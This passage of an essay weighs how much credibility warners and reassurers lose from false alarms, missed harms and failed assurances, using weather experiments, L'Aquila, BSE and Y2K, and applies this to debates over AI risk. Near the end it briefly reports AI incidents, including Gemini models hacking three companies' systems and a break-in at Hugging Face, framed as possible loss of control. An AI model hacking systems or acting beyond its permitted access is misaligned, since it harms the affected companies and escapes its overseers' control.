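LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) report such an experiment in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*. Students played the manager of a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. On each of 60 nights, they saw a temperature forecast and decided whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000 in pretend money, and failing to salt before a freeze brought a $5,000 penalty. Students who managed their budget well won small amounts of real money. LeClerc's doctoral dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), gives the full results for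 the 354 students in the final analysis.

Most of the students also had a computer aid that recommended for or against salting. The researchers changed how likely a freeze had to be before the aid recommended salt. The ideal threshold was 20%, because at that point the cost of salting equals the expected penalty (20% of $5,000 is $1,000). There were 18 freezing nights, so the number that the aid missed follows from its record:

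| Aid recommends salt if the chance of a freeze is at least | False alarms, out of all recommendations to salt | Freezing nights missed | Average trust (1 to 6) | Compliance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 of 56 (68%) | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 29 of 45 (64%) | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 18 of 30 (60%) | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 8 of 15 (53%) | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

The compliance score compares the students' choices with those of a control group that had no aid. A score of 1.00 means the advice made no difference.

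Students whose aid gave false alarms 68% of the time trusted the forecasts less, followed the advice less and made worse decisions than students whose aid did so 64% of the time. The loss of trust was moderate, about a third of a standard deviation, but noticeable for nine extra false alarms.

Students with the 40% aid, at the other end of the table, gave the highest trust ratings of the four groups, but its advice had no influence on them. A survey that only measured trust would therefore have ranked this aid the best. The trust question was about the temperature forecasts and the compliance score was about the advice, which may explain part of the difference. The students were also right not to follow the aid, since its advice was to leave the roads alone even at a 35% chance of a freeze, and it missed 11 of 18 freezes.

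Some students also saw the probability of a freeze next to the advice. Among those whose aid used the 20% threshold, this raised the compliance score from 1.11 to 1.20 and cut the expected cost of a decision from about $1,050 to $991. Trust also rose, from 2.42 to 2.83, though that difference could be due to chance. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30%, which reduced false alarms from 64% to 60%, had no reliable effect on compliance, cost or trust. Telling people how uncertain a warning was therefore helped more than making warnings slightly more accurate.

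A likely reason is that a plain recommendation to salt looks wrong whenever the night stays above freezing, while people told there is a 25% chance of a freeze can treat such a night as normal, since it should happen three times out of four. Similarly, a researcher who says there is a 10% chance that a model will help someone build a weapon would presumably lose less credibility if it doesn't than one who says that it will. But the students saw 60 forecasts and could check whether 25% meant about one night in four, which nobody can do with a single estimate about AI.

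### Newer experiments, and a town with a faulty siren

Recent work has mostly found some cry-wolf effect when people experience the false alarms themselves. In *Check or reject?*, von der Linde, Göcke and colleagues (2025) had people use a fire-warning app on their phones for two weeks. In the first of two field experiments, with 265 users, false alarms reduced people's trust in the app and their intention to keep using it.

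In July 2020, a crew working on the warning system in Carnation, a town of about 2,000 people below a large dam in Washington State, accidentally set off sirens announcing that the dam had failed. People fled, and traffic jammed the road out of town. Over four years the town had eight false alarms. The mayor, Jim Ribail, drove up to the evacuation site each time to meet residents, but Nautilus reports that he found "nobody's coming up". One resident who had feared for her life the first time said she would now wait to find out whether the alarm was real.

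Not everyone in Carnation stopped listening, and the director of the senior centre said the episode had left the centre better prepared. Reactions in Hawaii were also mixed after an emergency phone alert in January 2018 wrongly announced an incoming ballistic missile. In a later survey, at least one person said he could never trust the state's emergency agency again, while others said they would be more ready to act next time.

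One false alarm seems to do much less harm than a series of them. In the briefing *False Alarms and Near Misses*, Brenda Mackie of University College London's Warning Research Centre writes that people usually respond just as well to the next warning if they understand why the last one was false. This fits the finding that people lose less trust over an error when it is handled openly. Understanding the cause probably doesn't always help, since the people of Carnation ignored their siren because they knew it was faulty.

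### What missed alarms do to the next warning

Most cry-wolf studies compare higher and lower rates of false alarms. *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) compares false alarms directly with missed ones, which is closer to comparing campaigners' false alarms with developers' false reassurances.

Members of the public in Britain played ten rounds, each representing a season that might bring extreme weather. They began each round with 500 points, saw a forecast, and said how many points they would give up for full protection. The forecast gave the probability of an extreme season and included a warning if that probability was 60% or more. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three forecasting systems for the first nine rounds. With the accurate system, false alarms and misses each occurred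 in about 13% of seasons. The second system gave false alarms in 48% of seasons, and the third missed extreme weather in 47%.

People who had experienced many false alarms paid less for protection when a warning came, which is the cry-wolf effect, but they paid no less than others when there was no warning. People who had experienced many misses, where harm came without a warning, paid more when there was no warning, as one would expect. They also paid more when there was a warning, which surprised the researchers.

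So misses in the experiment led people to protect themselves whatever the forecaster said, rather than to ignore warnings. In the survey by Ripberger and colleagues, however, people who thought that the weather service missed tornadoes said they would respond less to its next warning. The two results may be compatible. Someone who has lost money or a roof to an unforecast storm has learned both that storms are dangerous and that the forecaster is unreliable, and the first lesson may outweigh the second. Players in the experiment lost points with every miss, while people in the survey may only have heard about missed tornadoes.

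If this carries over to AI, a developer whose assurances repeatedly fail would lose the ability to reassure people but might still be able to frighten them. A campaigner needs only to be able to frighten people, and would lose that ability after many false alarms. The effects in the experiment were small, however. The stated probability mattered much more than the system's past errors, and people with either faulty system still paid more when the forecast was worse. After a warning, those who had seen many misses responded less to the stated probability, so they tended to overpay when the danger was slight.

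People also dislike misses more than false alarms when asked to grade forecasts. In *Which forecast errors matter most?*, Sauter and Wapler (2026) showed posters of invented cases to visitors at two open days of the German weather service. In some cases the visitor had cancelled an outing because of forecast bad weather that never came, and in others the weather was worse than forecast. On the German school scale, where 1 is best and 6 is worst, false alarms received an average grade of 3.36 and missed events 3.85. The worst grade, 4.35, went to a forecast of showers with dry breaks on a day when the rain didn't stop. The 1,424 votes came from people who chose to visit a weather office, and the stakes were a spoiled outing, so the gap might well be different for a more serious danger.

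### The technician and the official at L'Aquila

A forecaster who misses a tornado has usually just given no warning, rather than a false reassurance. One of the best-known false reassurances comes from L'Aquila, an Italian town that small earthquakes shook for months in early 2009.

Giampaolo Giuliani, a technician at a nearby physics laboratory, believed he could predict earthquakes by measuring radon, a gas that escapes from rock. In late March he warned of a damaging earthquake at Sulmona, a town about 50 kilometres away, but it didn't come. The authorities reported Giuliani to the police for spreading alarm and made him take his findings off the internet.

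On 31 March Italy's Civil Protection Department brought a commission of scientists to L'Aquila to discuss the tremors. Bernardo De Bernardinis, the department's deputy head, told a television interviewer that there was no danger because the tremors were gradually releasing the energy. Seismologists don't accept this reasoning. When the interviewer asked whether people should relax with a glass of wine, De Bernardinis agreed. Six days later a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people. Relatives of some of the dead said their families would normally have slept outdoors after a tremor, but stayed inside because of what the officials had said.

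In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the scientists but upheld the conviction of De Bernardinis, who had told the public not to worry, and reduced his sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions a year later.

An international commission of experts, which the Italian government set up after the earthquake, found no evidence that Giuliani had given the authorities a valid prediction of it. Anyone who had believed his warning and driven from Sulmona to L'Aquila would have been in much greater danger. Giuliani nevertheless became famous, and many news reports presented him as having predicted the earthquake. If no earthquake had struck L'Aquila, people would probably remember him as a crank and would not remember De Bernardinis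 at all.

So both men's reputations seem to have depended on the later disaster and little on the quality of their evidence. The court case is also an imperfect measure of credibility, because a manslaughter verdict assigns blame for deaths and doesn't show how many people in L'Aquila stopped believing the Civil Protection Department.

The verdict may have changed how officials spoke, though. In January 2013, three months after the first convictions, officials in the Garfagnana area of Tuscany told people that another strong earthquake was possible. Thousands spent a night outside their homes, but no strong earthquake came. If officials expect prison for a false reassurance and only mild ridicule for a false alarm, they have an obvious reason to issue warnings more readily.

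Volcanoes show a similar pattern. According to *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, people later judged the 1976 evacuation around La Soufrière to have been justified even though the feared eruption never came, while failures to warn at Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia, Ontake in Japan and Whakaari in New Zealand drew lasting criticism. (The paper places this La Soufrière on Saint Vincent, but the 1976 evacuation was around the volcano of the same name on Guadeloupe.) These are a few famous cases, and a deadly failure to warn is much more likely to become famous than an unnecessary evacuation.

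### British beef

The British government based its assurances about beef on expert advice. In February 1989 a working party under the zoologist Richard Southwood advised ministers that bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or mad cow disease) was unlikely to harm people. It added that the consequences would be extremely serious if this judgement was wrong. Ministers repeated the reassurance far more often than the warning. In May 1990, after a cat had died of a similar disease, the agriculture minister John Gummer offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras.

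Richard Lacey, a microbiologist at the University of Leeds and a critic of the government, called in 1990 for the slaughter of herds infected with BSE and warned that Britain could lose a generation of people. A committee of MPs treated him as having lost touch with reality. Lacey was right that BSE could infect people, but he greatly overestimated how many it might kill. The human disease has killed about 178 people in Britain.

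A public inquiry into BSE, led by the judge Lord Phillips, reported in October 2000 that the government had not lied. Ministers and officials believed the risk to people was remote, and they were so anxious to prevent an alarmist overreaction that they ran what the inquiry called a "campaign of reassurance", which it judged a mistake. The public felt betrayed when the government announced the possible link to human disease in 1996, and the inquiry concluded that BSE had damaged confidence in what the government said about risk.

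This matters to anyone who gives assurances in good faith. An honest mistake ought to damage credibility less than a lie, but people could see only that ministers had said beef was safe and that young people were now dying. The inquiry took almost three years to establish that the ministers had believed what they said, and by then most people had presumably made up their minds.

The government's loss of trust is harder to measure because it had so little to begin with. In polls by the company MORI, only about one person in ten trusted government ministers in general to tell the truth in 1993, three years before the announcement, and the figure was about the same in 1997. The damage was easier to see in the fall in beef sales and in the European Union's ban on exports of British beef, imposed within a week of the announcement. In 2000 Britain gave responsibility for food safety to a new Food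 Standards Agency, largely because people no longer believed that a ministry that looked after farmers would also protect consumers.

The ministry Gummer had led no longer exists, but his career survived. He entered the House of Lords and, from 2012 to 2023, chaired the committee that advises the government on climate change, where his job was largely to warn people about a risk.

### How AI differs from tornadoes

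Tornado warnings are unusually easy to learn from. Each one covers a specific area and expires at a set time, so anybody can find out within about an hour whether it was right. The National Weather Service issues thousands of them in much the same words, and people can look up how often it is wrong before deciding how seriously to take the next one.

Warnings about AI have almost none of these features. They come from many people, they describe different dangers, and many have no date. An assurance that a model is safe has no expiry date either, and the assurances about beef took ten years to fail after BSE was discovered. Lim told Nautilus that how people respond to tornado alarms where such alarms are familiar may be a poor guide to how they would respond to an unprecedented dam failure. Most of the AI dangers that people argue about are more like the dam failure than the tornadoes.

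Yet even people in tornado country don't learn how often warnings are wrong. They greatly overestimate the warnings' accuracy, and in Trainor's study their estimates correlated with how much they already trusted the forecaster. If people can't keep an accurate count of events they can see for themselves, they are unlikely to keep one of failed predictions about AI. Their judgments will depend even more on whether they already like the speaker and on whoever counts the failures for them.

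The people who count false alarms and failed assurances about AI usually have a side. Critics of AI warnings publish lists of false alarms, such as the one by Jones, and critics of the developers keep lists of broken promises. The public could therefore easily overestimate the rates of both. Researchers found that the public underestimates the false-alarm rate for tornadoes, perhaps partly because nobody campaigns against the National Weather Service by publishing its false alarms.

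Warnings also differ in what people must do in response. Sheltering in the basement takes a family half an hour, so it can be sensible to obey a source that is wrong three times out of four. A government that halts the development of an AI model gives up much more, so people will demand a better record from those who ask for it.

Fear of looking foolish may also stop people from giving some AI warnings. In *Crying wolf*, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024) ran ten studies with 5,342 people and found them reluctant to warn of unlikely but very large dangers, because they expected blame if nothing happened. In one study, 500 AI researchers worried more about criticism for warning of an unlikely AI catastrophe than for warning of a likely but moderate harm, although the instructions said that both were equally important to prepare for. The expectation of blame was partly right, since people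 judged the same warning less justified if the danger didn't materialise. But when the person giving the warning had said at the start that the danger was unlikely and still worth preparing for, people trusted them more and blamed them less after nothing happened.

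## How much should a reasonable listener mark down each kind of error?

Surveys and experiments show how people react to errors, but not whether those reactions make sense. A false alarm may reflect poor judgement, but even a good warning system produces one occasionally. To tell the difference, a listener needs some idea of how often a careful speaker would be wrong.

### When a warning is worth giving

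Weather researchers use a simple rule called the cost-loss model. Suppose that acting on a warning costs C, the harm would cost L, and acting prevents the harm completely. Someone who acts pays C whatever happens. Someone who does nothing pays L if the harm comes, and if the probability of that is p, the average cost is p × L. Acting is therefore worthwhile when p × L is greater than C, which is the same as:

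p > C / L

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, applied this rule to Aesop's fable. Answering the boy's call costs six villagers an hour's work each, at $10 an hour, or $60 in total. A wolf that eats three sheep at $200 each costs them $600. The boy should therefore shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. If he were always only just above 10% sure, about 90% of his alarms would be false even though he was doing the job perfectly, but in practice he would sometimes have better evidence. If every probability from 0 to 100% came up equally often, 45% of his alarms would be false.

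Katja Grace, an AI researcher, has used the same reasoning to defend people who warn about AI. If losing the flock is a hundred times worse than answering a false alarm, an alarm is worth answering when the chance of a wolf is at least 1%, even if that means up to 99 false alarms for each real wolf. Grace objects to the assumption that one unfulfilled warning should embarrass whoever gave it.

The loss in the rule includes only the harm that acting would prevent. Suppose a catastrophe would do a hundred times as much harm as a pause in AI development, but the pause would remove only a tenth of the danger. The ratio of the harm from pausing to the harm prevented is then 1 to 10, so the threshold for acting rises from 1% to 10%. People who agree about how bad a catastrophe would be can still disagree about whether to act on a warning, because they have different views on whether the proposed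 remedy would work.

### Listeners with different stakes

One of Grace's readers replied that the shepherd and the neighbours may have different ratios. Suppose the shepherd's is 1 to 100 and the neighbours' is 1 to 10, perhaps because the sheep aren't theirs. If the chance of a wolf is between 1% and 10%, the shepherd is right to shout and the neighbours are right to ignore it. But the neighbours can't tell from a shout of "Wolf!" whether the chance is 5% or 60%. If it is 5% for most shouts, they may reasonably ignore them all.

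AI warnings have this problem too, since a campaigner who calls for a pause would lose little from it. But some expert estimates are above both thresholds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the judgements of 272 experts about the years 2025 to 2030. On average, they put the chance of catastrophic harm from a competitive race between AI developers or states at 16.6%, and from false or misleading information at 12.8%. A listener with a ratio of 1 to 10 who believes these figures should act as well. A listener who refuses presumably thinks the experts are wrong, so the disagreement is again about credibility.

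Roulston and Smith also asked what a forecaster should do if false alarms make people less willing to respond. In their simplest version, the share of people who respond equals the forecaster's threshold for warning, so a forecaster who warns at a 10% probability gets a response from 10% of people. If protection costs very little compared with the loss, the best threshold is about 58%. Britain's Met Office was using a similar threshold, 60%, for its early warnings of severe weather, which looks far too high under the basic rule.

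For rare dangers, waiting until nearly certain brought little benefit, so this result gives people who worry about AI little reason to hold back warnings to save their credibility. When confident forecasts were rare and people were quite intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold for warning reduced the average cost by less than 5%, because such people respond only to near-certain warnings, which hardly ever come. Roulston and Smith acknowledged that nobody understood well how false alarms affect people's responses. They advised publishing the probability and letting people decide for themselves.

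A warner who wants to keep people's trust may also understate or exaggerate a threat. Alizamir, de Véricourt and Wang (2020), in *Warning Against Recurring Risks*, modelled a public agency that gets early information about repeated threats, such as pandemics. The agency's reputation is how accurate the public believes that information to be. In the model, an agency with a poor reputation plays threats down, and one with a good reputation sometimes exaggerates them. Only an agency with a middling reputation tells people everything it knows. A listener therefore has some reason to doubt both warnings and silence, even from an agency that is trying to prevent disasters.

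### What one error reveals

Listeners usually don't know how careful a speaker is and have to judge from results. Under Bayes' rule, the listener starts with odds that the speaker is careful, then multiplies them by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the speaker is careful divided by its probability if the speaker is careless. The numbers in the following example are invented.

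Suppose that harm follows 10% of a careful warner's alarms and 1% of an alarmist's, and a listener thinks a particular warner is equally likely to be either. Since 90% of the careful warner's alarms are false and 99% of the alarmist's are, one false alarm has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.99, or about 0.91. It lowers the listener's belief that the warner is careful from 50% to 48%. After ten false alarms in a row, that belief is 28%.

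Suppose that harm follows 0.1% of a careful reassurer's assurances and 5% of a careless one's. An assurance that proves false then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 / 5, or 0.02, and lowers a listener's belief that the speaker is careful from 50% to 2%. The warner would have to raise 41 false alarms to lose as much credibility. Recovery is also slow, because even a careless reassurer is usually right. Each correct assurance raises the odds that the speaker is careful by only about 5%, so the reassurer needs 78 of them to get back to 50%. By contrast, one alarm that comes true multiplies the warner's odds by ten, which makes up for 24 false alarms.

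The mild penalty for a false alarm doesn't depend much on the assumed error rates. If careful warners are wrong 90% of the time, one false alarm can lower the odds that a warner is careful by a tenth at most, because even an alarmist can't be wrong more than 100% of the time. The penalty for a failed assurance depends on those rates much more. If careless assurances failed 0.5% of the time instead of 5%, one failure would lower belief that the speaker is careful to 17%, not 2%.

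A small change in belief can change what a listener should do. At even odds, the warner's next alarm has a 5.5% chance of being real, the average of 10% and 1%. A villager with a ratio of 1 to 20, or 5%, should respond. After three false alarms the chance is 4.9%, and the same villager should stay at home. This is roughly what happens in the fable, and the villagers don't have to decide that the boy is a liar, or even that he is much more likely to be careless than careful.

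After a failed assurance, by contrast, belief in the speaker collapses, but the chance that the next assurance will fail rises only from about 2.6% to 4.9%. At that risk, a listener might reasonably keep using the system to draft emails but might not keep using it to run a hospital.

### Firm claims and hedged ones

Listeners who forgive other false warnings should still mark down false reports of incidents heavily. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that careful people who report AI incidents are wrong 2% of the time and careless ones 40%. One debunked report then lowers a listener's belief that the reporter is careful from 50% to 5%, nearly as far as a failed assurance does, and it would take seven confirmed reports to restore it.

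Reassurers can also limit the penalty by hedging. A developer might say there is a 10% chance that outsiders will get around a safeguard within a year. Suppose this happens to 10% of the careful developers who say so and 20% of the careless ones. A listener who was 50% confident that the developer was careful should still be 33% confident after a breach.

| Error (invented figures) | How often careful speakers make it | How often careless speakers make it | Belief that the speaker is careful, after one error |
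|---|---|---|---|
| An uncertain alarm comes to nothing | 90% | 99% | 48% |
| A hedged assurance fails | 10% | 20% | 33% |
| A report of an incident proves false | 2% | 40% | 5% |
| A firm assurance fails | 0.1% | 5% | 2% |

The penalty should depend on how confidently the speaker made the claim, not on whether it was a warning or a reassurance. Careful people make firm claims only when they have good evidence, so most errors in firm claims come from careless people. Colonel Hamilton's account of a drone simulation was a firm claim, and so was the official's assurance in L'Aquila that there was no danger.

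An experiment in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) supports this. Students played 100 rounds of a game in which they could pay for protection or risk losing 100 tokens. The average chance of a loss was 50%. For some students, protection cost 75 tokens, so it normally made sense to go without, and a useful forecast worked like a warning that they should pay. For others, it cost 25 tokens, so it normally made sense to pay, and a useful forecast worked like an assurance that the risk was low enough not to.

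Some students got a flat recommendation and others got the probability of a loss. When the forecast called for a change from the normal choice, the results were:

| | Followed a flat recommendation | Followed a stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Warning: pay this time | 62% | 88% |
| Assurance: don't pay this time | 68% | 94% |

Giving students the probability helped by 26 percentage points in both games. Students who had seen more wrong forecasts were less likely to follow the next one that called for a change, and this effect was larger for flat recommendations. The effect was also somewhat larger in the game with warnings, so the direction of the claim may matter a little. In a second study, Bolton and Katok explained to students how they had worked out the recommendations, but found little sign that this could replace giving the probability.

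### Warnings that are hard to count

The calculation that lowered belief from 50% to 28% assumed ten separate alarms, each with its own chance of coming true, but many AI warnings aren't separate in this way. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, a boy announces a 5% chance of a wolf on three occasions, and the villagers have stopped listening by the time the wolf eats them. A reader's comment on the parable distinguishes two boys. One says every day that a wolf might come some evening. The other says that a wolf is in the village now whenever he thinks the chance is at least 5%. Villagers can fairly count the second boy's false alarms, but the first boy is repeating a single forecast.

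Someone who gives a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years, as Hubinger did, is closer to the first boy. Suppose an alarmist would say the same when the real chance was 1%, and that the danger is spread evenly over the decade. A listener who starts out 50% confident that the speaker is careful should drop to 49.8% after one year without a catastrophe, and to 48% after ten. Repeating the warning every morning instead of once a year doesn't change these figures.

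Assurances can be just as hard to count. If a developer has released 78 versions of a chatbot without an accident, but all of them share a weakness that no attacker has looked for yet, the record is closer to one unfinished test than to 78 passed ones.

Almost nothing can contradict a vague claim, such as an undated warning of disaster or a promise of "robust safeguards". The likelihood ratio for later events is therefore close to 1, and they barely change what a listener believes about the speaker's reliability. Because this lets speakers protect their credibility by being vague, a reasonable listener should give vague claims little weight to begin with.

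### The Year 2000 bug

A warning that people heed can look exactly like a false alarm afterwards. This is often called the preparedness paradox, and the usual example is the Year 2000 (Y2K) bug.

The United States Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem subtitled its report *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) "Crisis Averted". *A Tale of Two Thousands*, in Communications of the ACM, argued that serious disruption could have followed if media hype had not spurred so many repairs in the final six months. The economist John Quiggin disagreed in *The Y2K scare* (2005), judging most of the hundreds of billions of dollars spent worldwide to be unproductive or at least misdirected.

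The lack of serious failures in well-prepared countries can't settle this, because both sides expected it. Results from places that did little are much better evidence. *Y2K* reports that, by the end, most people thought large organisations in the English-speaking world had fixed the problem but expected dire results elsewhere. Official travel advice told people to avoid countries such as Italy and Russia. Those predictions were testable, and they turned out to be wrong. *An echo of Y2K* (2009) adds that many organisations started their 2000 financial year in April or July 1999, well before they had finished their repairs, and none had serious problems.

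The comparison isn't perfect. Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the Senate committee, said there had been more trouble abroad than the press reported because people were too embarrassed to talk about it, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. But embarrassment could hardly have hidden the collapse of a banking system or power grid. Most likely, the bug was real and some repairs were necessary, but the predictions of widespread breakdown were wrong.

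The same test could work for AI if developers respond differently to a warning. Suppose researchers warn that a certain kind of model will help criminals unless it has a particular safeguard. If one developer adds the safeguard and another releases a similar model without it, the second model provides much better evidence of whether the warning was right. If every developer adds the safeguard, the researchers may never be able to prove they were right.

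Long quiet periods can mislead careful people too. Benoît and Dubra (2007), in *The Problem of Prevention*, argue that when people don't understand a risk well, good experiences can rationally lead them to underestimate it and spend too little on prevention. A listener who has heard years of AI warnings and seen no catastrophe can reasonably relax a little, but not as much as if the danger were a common one, because a rare danger produces long quiet periods even when it is real.

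### Errors that nobody can punish

The penalty for a false reassurance matters partly because it gives speakers a reason to be careful, but only if they expect to face it. If an AI system caused human extinction, nobody would be left to penalize the developer that had said it couldn't, or to credit the people who had warned that it could. Yet people who warn of extinction can look wrong for decades while it hasn't happened.

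The penalty may also fail in less extreme cases. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how a state could convince others that it won't misuse advanced AI. Normally a state can stake its reputation on a promise, because it would lose future cooperation by breaking it. But a state whose AI gave it a decisive advantage over all the others might no longer need their cooperation. The paper concludes that such a state would probably have too little left to lose for its promises to be credible on their own. The same seems true of a company that expects to become too powerful for regulators or customers to punish. Listeners should want evidence they can check before such a system exists, because the speaker's fear of embarrassment is a weaker sign of honesty than usual.

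### Keeping score

Grace accepts that people shouldn't be able to raise any number of alarms and then say each time that the danger was always unlikely. Grace proposes collecting detailed records of the predictions a person or movement makes and scoring them.

One common method is the Brier score, which squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A warner who gives a 10% chance to something that doesn't happen scores 0.01, a very small penalty. A developer who puts the chance of a failure at 0.1% and then has one scores 0.998, almost the worst possible, and so does a warner who is 99.9% sure of a disaster that doesn't happen.

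However, scoring takes many predictions. A careful warner whose alarms come true 10% of the time still has a 35% chance of being wrong ten times in a row. Fifty false alarms in a row would be strong evidence against a warner, since a careful one has only about a 0.5% chance of such a run, but listeners can't wait for fifty possible AI catastrophes before deciding whom to believe.

The scores would have to come from smaller questions with deadlines, such as whether outsiders will bypass a new model's safeguards within 90 days. Someone who answers these well may still be bad at judging the chance of a catastrophe, so a good score is only indirect evidence of how well they judge the largest dangers. But developers and their critics could answer the same questions before each release, and listeners could then compare their records.

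## What price have people paid for overclaiming about AI incidents?

In December 2024 Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, told a panel on AI that he was chairing at the newspaper's DealBook Summit that AI safety advocates, the researchers and campaigners who warn that advanced AI could be catastrophic, had a "crying wolf problem". He said people were starting to discount their predictions because AI systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world". If Roose was right, the advocates had already lost credibility over dangers they had mostly described as still to come.

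### The charge

The technology writer Daniel Jeffries has made the same accusation on Twitter. Sarah Guo, a venture capitalist on Roose's panel, attributed it to habit, saying that people had once thought everything from trains to electricity would end the world. *The Boy Who Cried AI* (Hendershott, 2026), a column in the Catholic magazine *Crisis*, appeared in September 2026, two weeks after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic. In it, Hendershott warned that people whose leaders constantly lie to them lose the ability to tell truth from falsehood.

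The charge of overclaiming is strongest when it doesn't depend on a failed forecast. Advocates have asked for special precautions for models at or near the frontier, developers have released those models anyway, and no catastrophe has followed. A listener could fairly conclude that advocates raise the alarm about every new model, so their warnings do little to identify the dangerous ones. Careful wording doesn't answer this complaint, which is about how low the threshold for warning is.

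Some critics think overclaiming also harms people other than those who do it. Marcus argues that predictions of doom drowned out many calmer ones and made the companies that build generative AI far more powerful than they deserve to be. Jones expects the public to suspect that talk of extinction is a cover for everyday harms such as copyright theft. These are all claims about how audiences react, and nobody seems to have tested them directly.

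### A search for failed predictions

In January 2025 a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many readers worry about AI, looked for the predictions that advocates had supposedly got wrong. The writer admitted they were not neutral, because they thought the accusation was weak and that superintelligence would more likely than not arrive within ten years.

The writer looked first at trains, Guo's example, and found nobody credible who had expected them to end the world. Victorian doctors did worry that the jolting of railway carriages drove passengers mad, and some by-laws confined "insane persons" to a separate carriage. Electricity was similar, since people feared it mainly because of electrocutions. The Large Hadron Collider was a better match, because a man in Hawaii sued in 2008 to stop it, fearing that it would create a black hole and swallow the Earth. But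 physicists agreed almost unanimously that the collider was safe, and the writer had looked for a similar consensus about AI and found none.

None of the five accusations the writer had collected, including those by Roose and Jeffries, cited a specific prediction that had failed. So the writer asked Twitter for a specific forecast of AI catastrophe that events had since disproved, but no reply gave one.

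This is weak evidence that no such forecast exists. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and the writer admitted that most of their followers already agreed with them. The strict standard also excluded vague warnings and proposed rules, which are most of what the critics object to. The result is therefore evidence against the narrow charge of false prediction, but it has little bearing on the stronger charge about thresholds.

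Two of the replies were still embarrassing. Both concerned the amount of computing used to train a model, which researchers count in floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. In 2023 The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, had proposed strict requirements for models trained with between 10^23 and 10^26 operations, because it said such models could threaten humanity's existence if seriously misaligned. Developers would have had to withdraw any model they couldn't prove "absolutely trustworthy". But that summer Meta had already released Llama 2, a model above the lower limit, for anyone to download. The writer called the limit a mistake that had contributed to the impression of crying wolf.

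The other reply was about StopAI, a protest group. According to the reply, StopAI had claimed that any model above 10^23 operations risked causing rapid extinction, had demanded that developers delete all such models, and had later removed the claim from its website. The writer couldn't confirm this but didn't find it surprising, and considered it the clearest example of crying wolf in the search.

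The writer concluded that the AI safety community as a whole had not cried wolf, but said the accusation would be fair if AI capable of disempowering humanity did not appear within ten years at most. Such deadlines are rare in this debate. By the same reasoning, nobody can yet fairly accuse Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel prize-winning AI researcher, of crying wolf, because he predicted in 2023 that AI would surpass human intelligence in 5 to 20 years, and that forecast runs until 2043.

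A fair count would also include the warnings that came true. Millar (2026), in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*, lists several incidents that developers disclosed between July and September 2026. Besides the break-in at Hugging Face, they include the hacking of three companies' systems by Google's Gemini models in May. Jones's essay claiming that none of the industry's fears had come to pass appeared three weeks after Google announced those hacks. One of those fears was loss of control. People can argue about whether these incidents count as loss of control, but they made Jones's claim hard to defend by October.

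### How a rule comes to look like a forecast

Critics treat the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause as a failed prediction, and they treat other documents the same way. The forum writer also checked the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk and a *Time* article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic of the advocates. Neither gave a date for a catastrophe or said that the models of the day posed an immediate danger, and the statement didn't propose a policy.

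Computing thresholds are especially easy to misread because developers keep passing them. When a developer releases a model above the limit and nothing happens, a prediction seems to have failed. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz has parodied this reaction with a villager who sees no wolves, objects to a plan for a boy to watch the sheep, and tells the boy to stop crying wolf.

The confusion isn't entirely the critics' fault, since a strict rule does imply a serious danger. But one of the forum's readers recalled that most of the proposed thresholds were rules about who pays for damage, which imply much less. When advocates don't say how likely they think the harm is, listeners have to infer it from the severity of the rule.

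The writer therefore advised advocates to stress their uncertainty and to say that their proposals guard against a catastrophe that is possible but not certain. Some readers disagreed. One argued that hedged language never produces urgent political action, and that overconfidence damages credibility only with technical experts, who matter less than the public and policymakers. Another put the chance of disaster at about 90% and was willing to look foolish if it didn't happen. The experiments by Caviola and colleagues are evidence against the first reader's claim, because admitting that a danger was unlikely helped the warner.

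### The backlash due in 2028

Some people on the advocates' side had seen the problem coming. In 2023, when prominent scientists and company heads were endorsing warnings of extinction, another writer on the same forum worried that the campaign had been "too successful too soon". This writer thought that AI capable of threatening humanity was probably more than ten years away, and imagined how people would look back on 2023 from 2028. By then they would have enjoyed the benefits of AI and suffered some ordinary harms, but nothing close to extinction. They would remember the alarm as they remember *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 book about the collapse of industrial society, and politicians who had staked their reputations on the warnings would be embarrassed just as the real danger was beginning.

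The writer wanted advocates to say openly that the dangerous systems might be decades away. The writer also wanted them to work with researchers on present harms such as discrimination, and thought those researchers would probably look right in five years.

Readers were divided. Several thought AI would keep advancing so visibly that nobody would find the early warnings silly. Another replied that useful products would make the technology seem harmless, and that people would accuse the "doomers" of having slowed down something wonderful. Someone else pointed out that campaigners against nuclear weapons and climate change had held the public's attention for decades although their worst scenarios hadn't happened. One reader recalled that opponents of repealing America's net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally, had made specific predictions that failed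 almost entirely, and seemed to have lost nothing by it. These are casual impressions, but they suggest that supporters may judge a movement by its cause and pay little attention to its forecasts.

The backlash hasn't arrived so far. In September 2026, the digital rights group Fight for the Future described AI "doomerism" as going mainstream, though that is one group's impression and it is not yet 2028.

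### The drone test that never took place

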